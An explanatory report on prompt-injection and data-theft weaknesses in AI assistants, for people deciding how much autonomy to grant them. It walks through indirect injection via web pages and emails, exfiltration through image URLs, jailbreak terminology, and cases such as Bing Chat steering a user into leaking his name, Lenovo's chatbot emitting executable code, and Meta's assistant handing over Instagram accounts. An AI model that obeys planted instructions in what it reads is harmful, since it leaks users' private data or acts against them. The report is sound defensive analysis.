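# Security weaknesses of reactive AI assistants, and how to judge them before granting more autonomy

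## What a reactive assistant is and why text can steer it

A reactive AI assistant is a system built around a language model that runs only when someone asks it to, does a bounded task and then stops. Examples include customer-service chatbots, tools that summarise an email thread at the click of a button, and tools that suggest the next lines of a program while a developer types. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Further training makes it good at answering questions and following written instructions, but the ability to follow instructions also makes it vulnerable to attack. Since 2022, security researchers have repeatedly shown that a stranger who gets a few sentences into the text the model reads can change what it does for somebody else, without needing a password or breaking into anything.

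The word "reactive" comes from older research on software agents. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) gave an agent four properties: autonomy (it operates without people intervening directly), social ability (it communicates with people or other agents), reactivity (it responds in good time to changes around it) and pro-activeness (it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals). A reactive assistant has reactivity without pro-activeness, and even its reactivity is narrow, because it responds only to requests. It may keep notes from earlier conversations, but it does nothing between requests. Any harm it does therefore starts from something in its input or from a mistake by the model.

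This report does not cover scripted chatbots, which match a customer's words against a list and return one of a fixed set of replies that a person wrote in advance. A hostile customer can do little more than make such a chatbot return the wrong reply. A language model composes its reply piece by piece, so it can produce false statements, working web links and passages from other people's documents, and nobody can review every possible reply before release.

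A system's autonomy level is how much it may do without a person's approval. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines six such levels in a survey of security research on "vibe coding", the practice of describing software in plain language and having an AI system write most of the code.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What a person still approves |
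|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines in the open file | Every suggestion, before it goes in |
| L1 | Guided generation | Writes fragments of code in answer to a prompt | Whether to copy each fragment |
| L2 | Multi-file editing | Reads the project and proposes edits across files | Each set of changes |
| L3 | Tool-using agent | Runs commands, tests and outside tools | Individual commands or risky steps |
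| L4 | Autonomous agent | Plans, carries out and submits work | The finished result |
| L5 | Self-directed agent | Starts tasks on its own | The policies that govern it, and exceptions |

Systems at L0 to L2 are reactive, meaning they propose and a person decides what to do with the proposal. L3 is the first level at which the system executes actions, so a flaw can affect the developer's own machine or a build server. At L4 nobody approves the individual steps, and a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked the work. As Jha and colleagues point out, the levels describe how a product is used. The same coding agent can run at L2 when its owner approves every change and at L4 when it works unattended in the cloud.

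The scale fits assistants outside programming only loosely. A button that summarises an email sits at about L1. An assistant that searches a whole mailbox and drafts a reply for its user to send resembles L2. Search chatbots fit worst because they send queries to the web without asking each time. Each query is technically an action, though most users would call it part of answering, and it can carry information out as well as bring it in. A low level also doesn't limit how much an assistant can read, which is why Jha and colleagues treat information, authority and autonomy as separate dimensions. For example, a summarising tool that can read a company's entire document store has very little autonomy but access to a great deal of information.

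### How one model input comes together

The attacks depend on a step that the user never sees. Take an invented email assistant, the sample assistant, whose user asks it what a supplier wants done about a late order. Before any answer appears, the host application (the ordinary software around the model) goes through a routine like this one:

1. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. These tell the model that it is an email assistant, that it should be brief, and perhaps that it must not disclose certain things.
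2. It adds the conversation so far, along with any notes it saved from earlier sessions.
3. It adds the user's request.
4. It searches the mailbox for messages that bear on the request and copies the best matches into the input.
5. It joins all of this into one long text, with markers to show where each part begins, and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words that the software represents as numbers.
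6. The model computes from the whole sequence how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

Searching for relevant documents and copying them into the model's input is called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation. Developers need it because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time (the context window), and a mailbox or a large code project exceeds that limit. Retrieval usually ranks passages by how closely their content matches the request. Unless the developer adds a check on who wrote a passage, a stranger's email about the late order is ranked the same way as a colleague's.

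An attacker can exploit the ranking. Among the studies that Jha and colleagues review, Chang and colleagues showed that attackers can tune a text so that realistic retrieval systems pick it up, so they don't have to guess where the assistant will look. Zou and colleagues added five crafted texts per target question to a knowledge base of millions and got the answer they wanted almost every time. Their success rate does not transfer directly to a mailbox, because these were question-answering tests in which the attacker knew what the victim would ask. But the tests do show that a handful of bad documents can determine an answer even in a very large collection.

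Once the host application has joined the parts, nothing in the software enforces a separation between them. The developer's rules, the user's question and the stranger's email have become one sequence of tokens, and every token can influence the output. Companies train their models to give more weight to text that follows the developer's marker than to text from a retrieved document, and this usually works. But the training produces only a tendency, whereas an operating system enforces a rule when it denies access to a file. The programmer Simon Willison, who has blogged about the subject since 2022, reported on research into "role confusion". By his account, models attribute a passage to a source partly by its style, and not only by the marker in front of it.

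Developers have joined text in this way since they built the first products on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, was somewhat surprised that they assembled prompts by joining strings of text. A translation service's prompt could be one fixed sentence asking for a translation, followed by the customer's text. If that text also contained an instruction, the model might follow either one.

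### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Direct prompt injection is user input that makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. Someone chatting with a shop's assistant might get it to reveal its system prompt or promise a refund the shop does not offer. Here the user is the attacker, and the shop bears most of the loss.

In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in untrusted content, meaning any text the assistant reads that someone other than its user or developer could have written. The model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden text in his CV telling the model to approve him. The candidate has no account on the recruiter's system and never uses the model himself, but the recruiter, who did nothing unusual, gets a worthless score.

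Jailbreaking, unlike prompt injection, tries to get past the model's own safety training so that it produces material it would normally refuse to produce. It works on a model with no application around it. Willison (2024) objected to people using the two terms interchangeably. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted text with untrusted text.

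Not everyone distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, from the security vendor Pillar Security, notes that two standard references, the OWASP list of top risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. A product that promises protection against "prompt injection" may therefore have been tested only against jailbreaks, which would reveal little about how it handles a hostile email. Attackers can also combine the two techniques by putting a jailbreak in a web page that the victim's assistant fetches.

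Hostile text can do damage without containing any instruction. If the sample assistant retrieves a message that gives a false bank account number for the supplier, it may repeat the number while following its instructions exactly. Even a perfect detector of hidden instructions would not flag the message. Jha and colleagues call this kind of attack context poisoning and distinguish it from injection, because the attacker corrupts the information the answer is based on without changing the instructions.

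### The confused deputy

Long before language models, computer security researchers called part of this problem the "confused deputy". Suppose a hotel guest asks a porter to fetch a bag from room 212. The guest has no key to that room, but the porter has a master key and fetches the bag without asking whose room it is. The guest has used the porter's access to get into a room he couldn't enter himself.

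The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into something the machine can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. It could also write debugging notes to any file the user named. The company's billing records were in the same directory as the statistics. When one user named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the compiler used its permission to write there and overwrote the billing information.

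Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote the debugging notes was correct at first, and became wrong only when somebody later gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy concluded that the fault was that the compiler had authority from both the user and the operators but could not indicate which it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The operators give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, the user gives it one for the debugging notes, and each write must use one of the two. A user who has no capability for the billing file therefore cannot make the compiler write the notes there.

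The sample assistant is in the same position as the compiler. Its user has given it permission to read the mailbox, and a stranger's email supplies some of the words that determine how it uses that permission. Hardy's remedy can't be applied inside the model, because once the model has processed the stranger's sentence together with the user's request, nobody can tell which words in the answer rest on the user's authority and which on the stranger's.

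### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on websites that dates from the 1990s. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly programmed web shop builds each query by inserting whatever name the customer typed into the text of a fixed command. If a customer types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it as a command, even if it deletes a table.

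Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot for the name and supplies the name separately. The database treats whatever arrives for the slot as a value. Its fixed rules for what counts as a command exclude the slot's contents, so no name can become part of the command.

In September 2022 Willison hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for the two, and that text in the data field could still take it over. Four days after his first post, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that separating the inputs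 looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argued that comparing the two attacks misleads experienced security staff into expecting a similar fix. A database treats commands and values differently, and parameterised queries enforce that existing distinction. Some processors do something similar in hardware by tagging memory according to its purpose. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Text that a developer enters in two separate fields still reaches the model as one sequence.

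Developers can train a model to rank instructions above data, mark the data as data, or try to detect attacks before they reach the model. In David C's view, all three impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. They make attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep rephrasing. He therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair his compiler, but the developer of an assistant has to assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong person and limit what it can do as a result, preferably with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement. One rule he recommends, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. This is close to Hardy's remedy, applied to the application around the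 model.

David C writes only of a "good chance" that no full cure will come, and the argument concerns language models as companies build them today. It would not apply to a model whose architecture kept trusted and untrusted tokens apart. The security company Preamble describes a design of roughly that kind from 2022 in *5 Years of Defending AI*, though this is the company's account of its own history. But Jha and colleagues still list deterministic separation as an open problem for coding tools in 2026.

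Separating instructions from data would also leave a difficulty that databases do not have, because users often want an assistant to act on instructions in a document. A developer who asks for help installing a software package wants the assistant to use the commands in its installation guide. Likewise, the user of the sample assistant may ask it to prepare whatever a colleague's email requests. Whether a sentence counts as an instruction or as data then depends on what the user meant, which a label attached beforehand cannot capture.

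The practical advice for a developer deciding what to build now is the same whether or not the obstacle is permanent. David C says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases but before most of them had adopted the fix. He expects a similar wave of attacks if companies put language models into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

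### From a curiosity to an attack on other people

The first report of the problem was private. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) recounts that the company wrote to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and kept quiet until 22 September. An outside account, Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), gives the same order of events, crediting Jon Cefalu with the report in May and Riley Goodside with making the weakness public in September. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September, the day after Goodside's posts. Willison (2025) later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had already used the term in writing of "a prompt-injection attack" on 13 May 2022.

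Preamble describes the models of 2022 as cut off from outside systems, with little for an attacker to gain. In most examples from that time, people typed directly to a model, and the typical result was a leaked prompt or an embarrassing reply from a company's Twitter bot.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the attacker takes no part in the conversation. They introduced the term indirect prompt injection for these attacks in February 2023, and a later revision of the paper covers GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Their main real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could run in a sidebar of the Edge browser and read whatever page the user had open. The researchers wrote instructions into invisible comments in web pages, then opened the pages and chatted with Bing Chat. They stored the pages on their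 own computers, which kept the hostile text off the public web.

In one session, the researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about his work and learned that he was a journalist. Once it had a name, it urged him to follow a link containing a code based on that name, so that clicking would have sent the name to the attacker. The planted text specified the goal and included an instruction to be persuasive without arousing suspicion, but the model came up with the tactics. In other sessions, Bing Chat promoted a fake gift card, gave false summaries of search results, avoided the *New York Times* as a source and denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The planted instructions usually stayed in force for the rest of the conversation. At the time, Bing Chat ended a session if the user typed in a jailbreak, but similar text on a web page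 got through, apparently because Microsoft was filtering what users typed and not the pages.

Code completion was harder to steer. The researchers put instructions in a comment inside a software package and opened it alongside GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the developer types. The comment could change the suggestions while Copilot included it in the model's input, but the effect was very sensitive to the surrounding code and weakened considerably in larger programs. GitHub kept secret its rules for assembling the input, so Greshake and colleagues left open whether the attack would work in ordinary use.

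The researchers reported no success rates for any of this. Their evidence is sample conversations, some with Bing Chat and some with mock applications they built, so it shows that the attack is possible but gives little idea how often it would succeed. Many of the planted texts worked at the first attempt, which suggests that the attack takes little effort. The researchers left the spelling mistakes in to show this.

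Greshake and colleagues tested a mock application that could read email, look up the address book and send messages. A single incoming email made it forward the hostile text to other people. They expected worms of this kind to spread through email programs with built-in language models, and thought the danger would grow as systems acted with less human oversight. They named Microsoft 365 Copilot as a product already moving towards automatic handling of messages, but could not test it because they had no access. In 2025 other researchers disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that starts with one incoming email and does not require the assistant to have permission to send email.

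## Listing what the assistant reads, what it can reach and where its output goes

Reading a product's feature list is not enough to find its weaknesses, because an assistant that cannot send emails can still leak them. A security review starts with an inventory of the whole system, since the same model can be nearly harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Matsuoka (2026) argues in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the model and the software around it must be analysed together, because that software supplies the memory, the credentials and the network access.

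The reviewer makes three lists:

1. **Inputs.** Write down every source of text that can end up in the model's input, and who can write to each. This is often a larger group than the people who normally do. For example, a customer database that only staff can edit still contains strangers' text if a form on the website feeds it.
2. **Data and permissions.** Write down everything the assistant can open, and whose account it uses to do so.
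3. **Exits.** An exit is any route by which data can leave the system. To find the exits, follow each output past the model and note every program that handles it afterwards.

Evoke Security (2025), a security company, recommends a similar first step that includes mapping how data moves between the sources, models and tools. The lists need updating whenever someone connects a new tool. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that a tool's risk depends on what data it can access, what it can change and whether it can communicate externally.

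### The sample assistant's inventory

The sample assistant searches one employee's inbox and the files her colleagues share with her. It drafts replies and displays answers with headings, links and pictures. It has no way to send a message, so she has to press the button herself. Its inventory might look like this:

| List | Item | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | System prompt | Only the developer can write to it |
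| Inputs | The employee's request | She writes it, but she may paste in other people's text or follow a link that fills it in |
| Inputs | Inbox and attachments | Anyone who knows her address can write to them |
| Inputs | Shared files | Colleagues and outside partners with editing rights can write to them |
| Inputs | Notes from earlier sessions | The assistant writes them, possibly copying text from any other input |
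| Data | Inbox | Contracts, private correspondence, password-reset messages |
| Data | Shared files | Every file her account can open, including those she has never heard of |
| Exits | Picture in an answer | The display software requests it from whatever server the address names |
| Exits | Link in an answer | Preview software may request the page before she clicks |
| Exits | Saved draft or file | Other programs may convert it or make a thumbnail, and load whatever it links to |
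| Exits | Text on the screen | She may act on it or pass it on |

Reviewers can easily miss that someone else may have written part of the employee's request. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a flaw that let attackers use crafted links and prompt injection to steal emails and authentication codes from Microsoft's workplace assistant. The security company Varonis found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it.

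### How data leaves in a web address

The exits exist because the host application does things with the model's output that the model cannot do itself. A developer who left out the send function might well have overlooked them and left the exits list empty.

A web address can carry information as well as identify a page. Many addresses end in a question mark followed by a label and a value, such as the width at which a server should return a picture. When a browser requests the picture, it sends the server the whole address, including that value, and the server usually logs it. The value could instead be a customer's order number, which whoever runs the server would then have.

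An attacker can use this in four steps:

1. A stranger's email contains instructions that the model follows. They make it find some private information and write out the address of a picture on the stranger's server, with the information at the end.
2. The model produces the address as part of its answer. At this point it is only text, and nothing has left the system.
3. The display software recognises the notation for a picture and requests it so that it can show it.
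4. The stranger reads the information in the server's log.

The picture doesn't have to exist, because the data travels in the request for it. The employee may see a broken image or nothing unusual. Security researchers call an attack zero-click if it needs nothing from the victim beyond normal use of the product. Fortune (2025) reported that EchoLeak was the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent.

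An ordinary link normally sends nothing until someone clicks it, but many programs fetch the linked page in advance to show its title, and that request includes the whole address. Saved files can also leak data. If the assistant saves a draft that contains a linked picture, a program that converts the file or makes a thumbnail may request the picture hours later, when nobody is using the assistant. The Frontier Model Forum describes stealing data through the values in a custom address as a common technique.

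### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally.

If a system has all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the content that make the model fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Willison counts any web request as external communication, including loading an image, as well as a link that the user has to click. By that standard, the sample assistant has the full trifecta even though it cannot send email.

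He listed 14 cases in AI products between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for the iPhone. He also listed three more from the weeks before his post. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could be sent out. The list shows how often companies ship products with this weakness, but it doesn't show how often criminals have exploited it.

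Vendors can do less to protect users who combine tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, makes combining them easy. Willison gives the example of GitHub's own MCP tool, which supplied the whole trifecta by itself because it could read public bug reports that anyone may file, read private code and publish proposed changes.

The practical advice is to remove at least one element completely. *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* (Willison, 2025) responds to an *Economist* article that urged AI engineers to work like Victorian bridge builders, who built in spare strength to allow for unreliable iron. Willison agrees that language models are unreliable in a similar way, but he thinks the comparison fails for security because if one attack in a hundred gets through, an attacker will look for that one. He adds that the route for sending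 data out is generally the easiest element to remove.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, turned the trifecta into a broader design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
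- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something that lasts, such as a file, a setting or a booking. An agent that needs all three properties should not run on its own. At a minimum, a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. Meta allows an agent to change its pair of properties during a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The name comes from a guideline that Google's Chromium browser project added in 2019. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, recounts that the guideline tells programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

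The sample assistant has A and B by design, and automatic image loading gives it C, so it fails. Someone who looked only at its tools would miss C and pass it. Asking the employee to approve each reply before it goes out would not change this, because the software requests the image while displaying the answer, before she has read anything.

To pass, the assistant has to lose one of the three, and each costs the employee something different.

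Removing A would mean letting the assistant read only mail from approved senders, so she could no longer ask it about an order from a new customer. Even then, a trusted colleague could forward a stranger's email with the hidden text still in it.

Without B, the assistant could not search her mailbox or files, which is most of the reason for having it. A reduced version that saw only the message open on her screen could still summarise it, and an attacker who planted text in that message could steal little beyond the message itself.

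Removing C would be the least disruptive option here. The software would display answers without external images, stop previewing links and remove externally loaded content from the files it saves. She would lose logos and some charts. She could keep links to her source documents if the host application, rather than the model, supplied them. Meta applies a similar restriction to a hypothetical travel assistant, which may visit web addresses returned by trusted sources but not ones it has composed itself.

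The same choice would significantly limit an assistant whose job is to send mail. The email bot in Meta's example would need a list of trusted recipients or a person to check every draft. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that such restrictions can make an agent less useful and leaves the trade-off to the company that deploys it.

### Objections, and harm without an exit

Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers*, two days after the rule appeared. He acknowledged that his trifecta covers only data theft, whereas an attacker can also make an agent with tools do other damage. Meta's rule also covers that damage, because C includes changes of state.

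He then objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled the overlap between any two properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B could therefore make changes only where they don't affect its user's security, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

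Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends on someone correctly judging which systems are sensitive. Suppose the sample assistant can save files in a folder that the accounts department uses to pay invoices. The folder may contain nothing secret, but a false invoice in it could cost the company money. Meta's wording also leaves unclear whether a draft in the employee's own mailbox counts as a change of state. A cautious reviewer would count it if another person or program acts on drafts without checking them.

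Even a system with no exits can give a false answer. Meta says that the rule does not protect against misinformation in an agent's response, which it classes among the "lower consequence" results of prompt injection. That description may be too mild for an office assistant. If the assistant repeats the supplier's false bank account number from the earlier example, the employee may send the money herself. She could notice the mistake, but she asked the assistant to avoid reading the whole thread. The inventory therefore includes text on the screen. The reviewer can list the decisions people make from the answers beside that item, and require them to check the original document when a mistake would do serious harm.

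### Files that too many people can open

Data can also reach the wrong person without an attacker. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and documents, and Microsoft says it uses only what the person asking already has permission to view. People Matters, citing a report by *Fortune*, explains that this permission is often too broad because of old sharing settings, public links and oversized groups. Slashdot, summarising an earlier press report, mentions IT departments that had chosen "allow all" for their company's human resources software.

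Such settings did less damage when finding a file took effort. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, told *Fortune* that permission systems relied on friction to deter curious employees, whereas "agents don't get frustrated or tired". He said Zenity had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access. A fictional TikTok sketch, in which a worker learns from Copilot that she is to lose her job, drew attention to the problem.

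Microsoft asked Copilot and business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to summarise the same files, and reports the results as of 18 May 2026 in *Security risks for customers using other AI tools to egress Microsoft 365 data*. None of the four could open a file that the user had no right to open, but all of them opened a file that contained sensitive information and had no confidentiality label, as long as the user had access. They all followed the permissions correctly, so the protection of sensitive information depended on whether the permissions were right.

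When the file had a label and a data-loss-prevention policy (a rule that stops software from processing marked material) was in place, Copilot did not process the file, but the other three did. This comparison means little because Microsoft wrote the paper to favour Copilot over its rivals, and the test used a policy for blocking Copilot. If an assistant works from a copy of a company's files and an employee loses access, the copy may not reflect the change until its next update, so the inventory should record whether the assistant reads the originals or a copy.

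Surveys suggest over-sharing is common, although the figures come from companies that sell software for managing Microsoft 365. ShareGate surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders in North America and Europe. HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data* reports that 29% said AI tools had already brought up sensitive internal data that should have been out of reach, and another 8% did not know. Even so, 93% were confident their controls were ready for AI. In July 2026 CoreView reported that 66% of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot deployments over fears of exposing confidential files, a figure that measures worry more than actual leaks.

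The direct remedy is to correct the permissions, starting with the files that the most people can open. In August 2026 Microsoft began offering administrators a report that lists individual files open to "Everyone except external users". Previously, administrators could see only which sites contained such groups. Correcting the permissions also limits attacks, because planted instructions can make the sample assistant search any file that the employee can open.

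Labels and policies provide a second barrier, but they can fail. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a bug first identified in January 2026 let Copilot Chat summarise emails marked confidential despite policies meant to prevent it. Microsoft says it has fixed the bug. Bargury, whose company sells AI security, compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of Whac-a-Mole and recommends watching for exposure and reacting fast. Monitoring can catch files that an administrator has missed, but the employee may read the answer before it raises an alarm.

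## What typed prompts and crafted links can make a chatbot do

Anyone who can open a company's chatbot can try to manipulate it, and can usually rephrase a failed attempt and try again. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) distinguishes two aims. In goal hijacking, the attacker gets the model to abandon the developer's task and print text the attacker chose. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets it to print the system prompt. Both are forms of direct prompt injection.

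Perez and Ribeiro tested GPT-3 models with 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications, such as a tool that corrects grammar. They inserted a short handwritten instruction to ignore the developer's task where a customer's text would normally go. Their software, PromptInject, built each attack from interchangeable parts, so they could change one thing at a time, such as the wording, the phrase the model was told to print, or the row of characters that separated the attack from the developer's text.

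Against text-davinci-002, the most capable model in the test, the main version of the attack replaced the task in 58.6% of attempts. This fell to 43.6% without the separating characters and rose to 70% when the phrase was harmless instead of hateful. Getting the model to leak its system prompt was harder. A plain request worked 2.9% of the time, but one disguised as an editing job worked 23.6% of the time. Testing only the plain request would have made the prompts seem almost safe.

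These figures are now history, since OpenAI has withdrawn the models. One of the paper's findings has also aged badly. The smallest model printed the attacker's phrase in only 13.8% of attempts, and Perez and Ribeiro suggested that models might become more vulnerable as they became more capable. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) found no such trend in four later models. The test again counted how often a model dropped its task and printed the attacker's marker:

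| Model | Attacker's text inserted unchanged | Attacker's text escaped first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

"Escaping" means converting web markup characters into harmless codes, which many web developers do routinely. It helped a little with the vulnerable models and made no difference to the one that wasn't vulnerable. GPT-4.1 mini is much newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo but did about as badly, so a company that moves its chatbot to a newer model has to test the chatbot again. The zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 applies only to the attack texts in this test, and others might work against it.

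### When manipulation is a security problem

In December 2023, Chris Bakke told the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with whatever the customer said and to call each answer legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. His screenshots spread widely, but the dealer did not sell him the car. Perez and Ribeiro call this kind of attack goal hijacking, and here it succeeded completely. It was still only an embarrassment, because the reply started no sale and went to Bakke himself, who could have made much the same picture with image-editing software.

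A chatbot can cost its owner more by giving a customer a wrong answer than by being attacked. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction afterwards, which contradicted the airline's policy on another page of its website. When Air Canada refused the refund, he took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

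The ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the error may not have come from a language model. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. Moffatt won because he had reasonably relied on what the company's website told him. Bakke probably could not have shown reasonable reliance, because he had dictated the chatbot's answer himself. A company therefore faces more legal risk from an ordinary wrong answer than from one a customer prompted as a joke, and a security test won't find ordinary wrong answers unless someone also checks replies against company policy.

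Manipulation becomes a security problem when it gives the attacker access or influence they should not have, for example over another person's data or account. Leaking a system prompt is a borderline case. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) argues that a rival could use a leaked prompt to copy the service, which would be a commercial loss. The leak becomes a security failure if the developer put a password in the prompt or relied on a rule in it to keep customers out of each other's records. It is safer for developers to assume that the prompt will become public.

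Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, Lena, shows how text alone can endanger the company that hosts a chatbot. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a cross-site scripting flaw, an old web security problem in which a website displays an outsider's text and a viewer's browser runs it as code. According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*, the researchers needed a single 400-character prompt. It began with an ordinary question about a laptop's specifications, then asked for the answer in several formats, including HTML, the language of web pages.

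The resulting code could run on the company's own machines and steal session cookies, which a website uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. Cybernews warned that an attacker might use them to get into the customer-support system and from there into other parts of the network. Researchers found this flaw, and the wider break-in remained hypothetical. Like the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot, the model only wrote text, but Lenovo's website treated that text as code.

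Attackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's support assistant, which Meta introduced in March 2026 and gave a role in recovering lost accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for tricking the assistant into resetting passwords spread on the messaging service Telegram at the end of May. The assistant would add a new email address to an existing Instagram account as part of its normal password-reset routine. Attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant. Others advertised stolen account names for sale, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Meta said on the Monday that it had fixed the problem, but more users reported losing their accounts on the Tuesday, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked.

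Willison (2026) thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection, because the attackers had simply asked. He blamed Meta for connecting a chatbot to a system that could hand over an account in one conversation. If he is right, even a model with perfect resistance to injection might have made the same mistake, because changing an email address is a normal request to make of a support assistant. The password-reset system should have required proof that the person owned the account.

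### Links that submit a prompt

An attacker who types a prompt himself is normally limited to his own session, but a crafted link lets him run one in someone else's. Many assistants accept a question as part of a web address, so that a bookmark or another website can start a search. If the assistant runs the question as soon as the page opens, a victim who clicks the link runs the attacker's prompt in her own chat. She is already logged in, so the prompt has access to everything she has allowed the assistant to open.

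A crafted link that sends a prompt to an assistant resembles an older attack called cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a command to a website where the visitor is logged in. In both attacks, the receiving system treats any request from the user's browser as the user's own. Training a model to give its user's messages more weight than retrieved documents doesn't help, because the attacker's text arrives as a user message. Software that screens links for known bad websites doesn't help much either, because the link leads to the assistant's real address.

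Varonis, the security company that found SearchLeak, calls the technique parameter-to-prompt injection. It credits Tenable and LayerX with earlier research on similar links for ChatGPT and Perplexity. In 2026 it published three attacks of this kind on Microsoft's Copilot assistants:

| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| Product | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Copilot Personal |
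| Entry | One click on a link | One click on a link | One click on a link |
| Data within reach | Name, location, chat history | Email, calendar, company files | Connected email, calendar and file accounts; chat history; saved memory |
| Exit | Copilot opens a web address | The browser loads a picture through Bing | Copilot opens a web address |
| Safeguard that failed | A check on outgoing data covered only the first request | Software cleaned the answer after the browser had loaded the picture | A hidden setting removed the need to press Enter |
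| Severity | No score from Varonis | Microsoft: critical; CVSS: 6.5 out of 10 | No score from Varonis |
| Fixed | January 2026, five months after the report | By June 2026 | 18 August 2026, eight months after the report |

All three were demonstrations by researchers. Microsoft says it has no evidence that anyone used SearchLeak maliciously, and Varonis has seen none for CoSnitch. Varonis sells data-security products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming readers, but it published its methods in detail and Microsoft fixed all three flaws.

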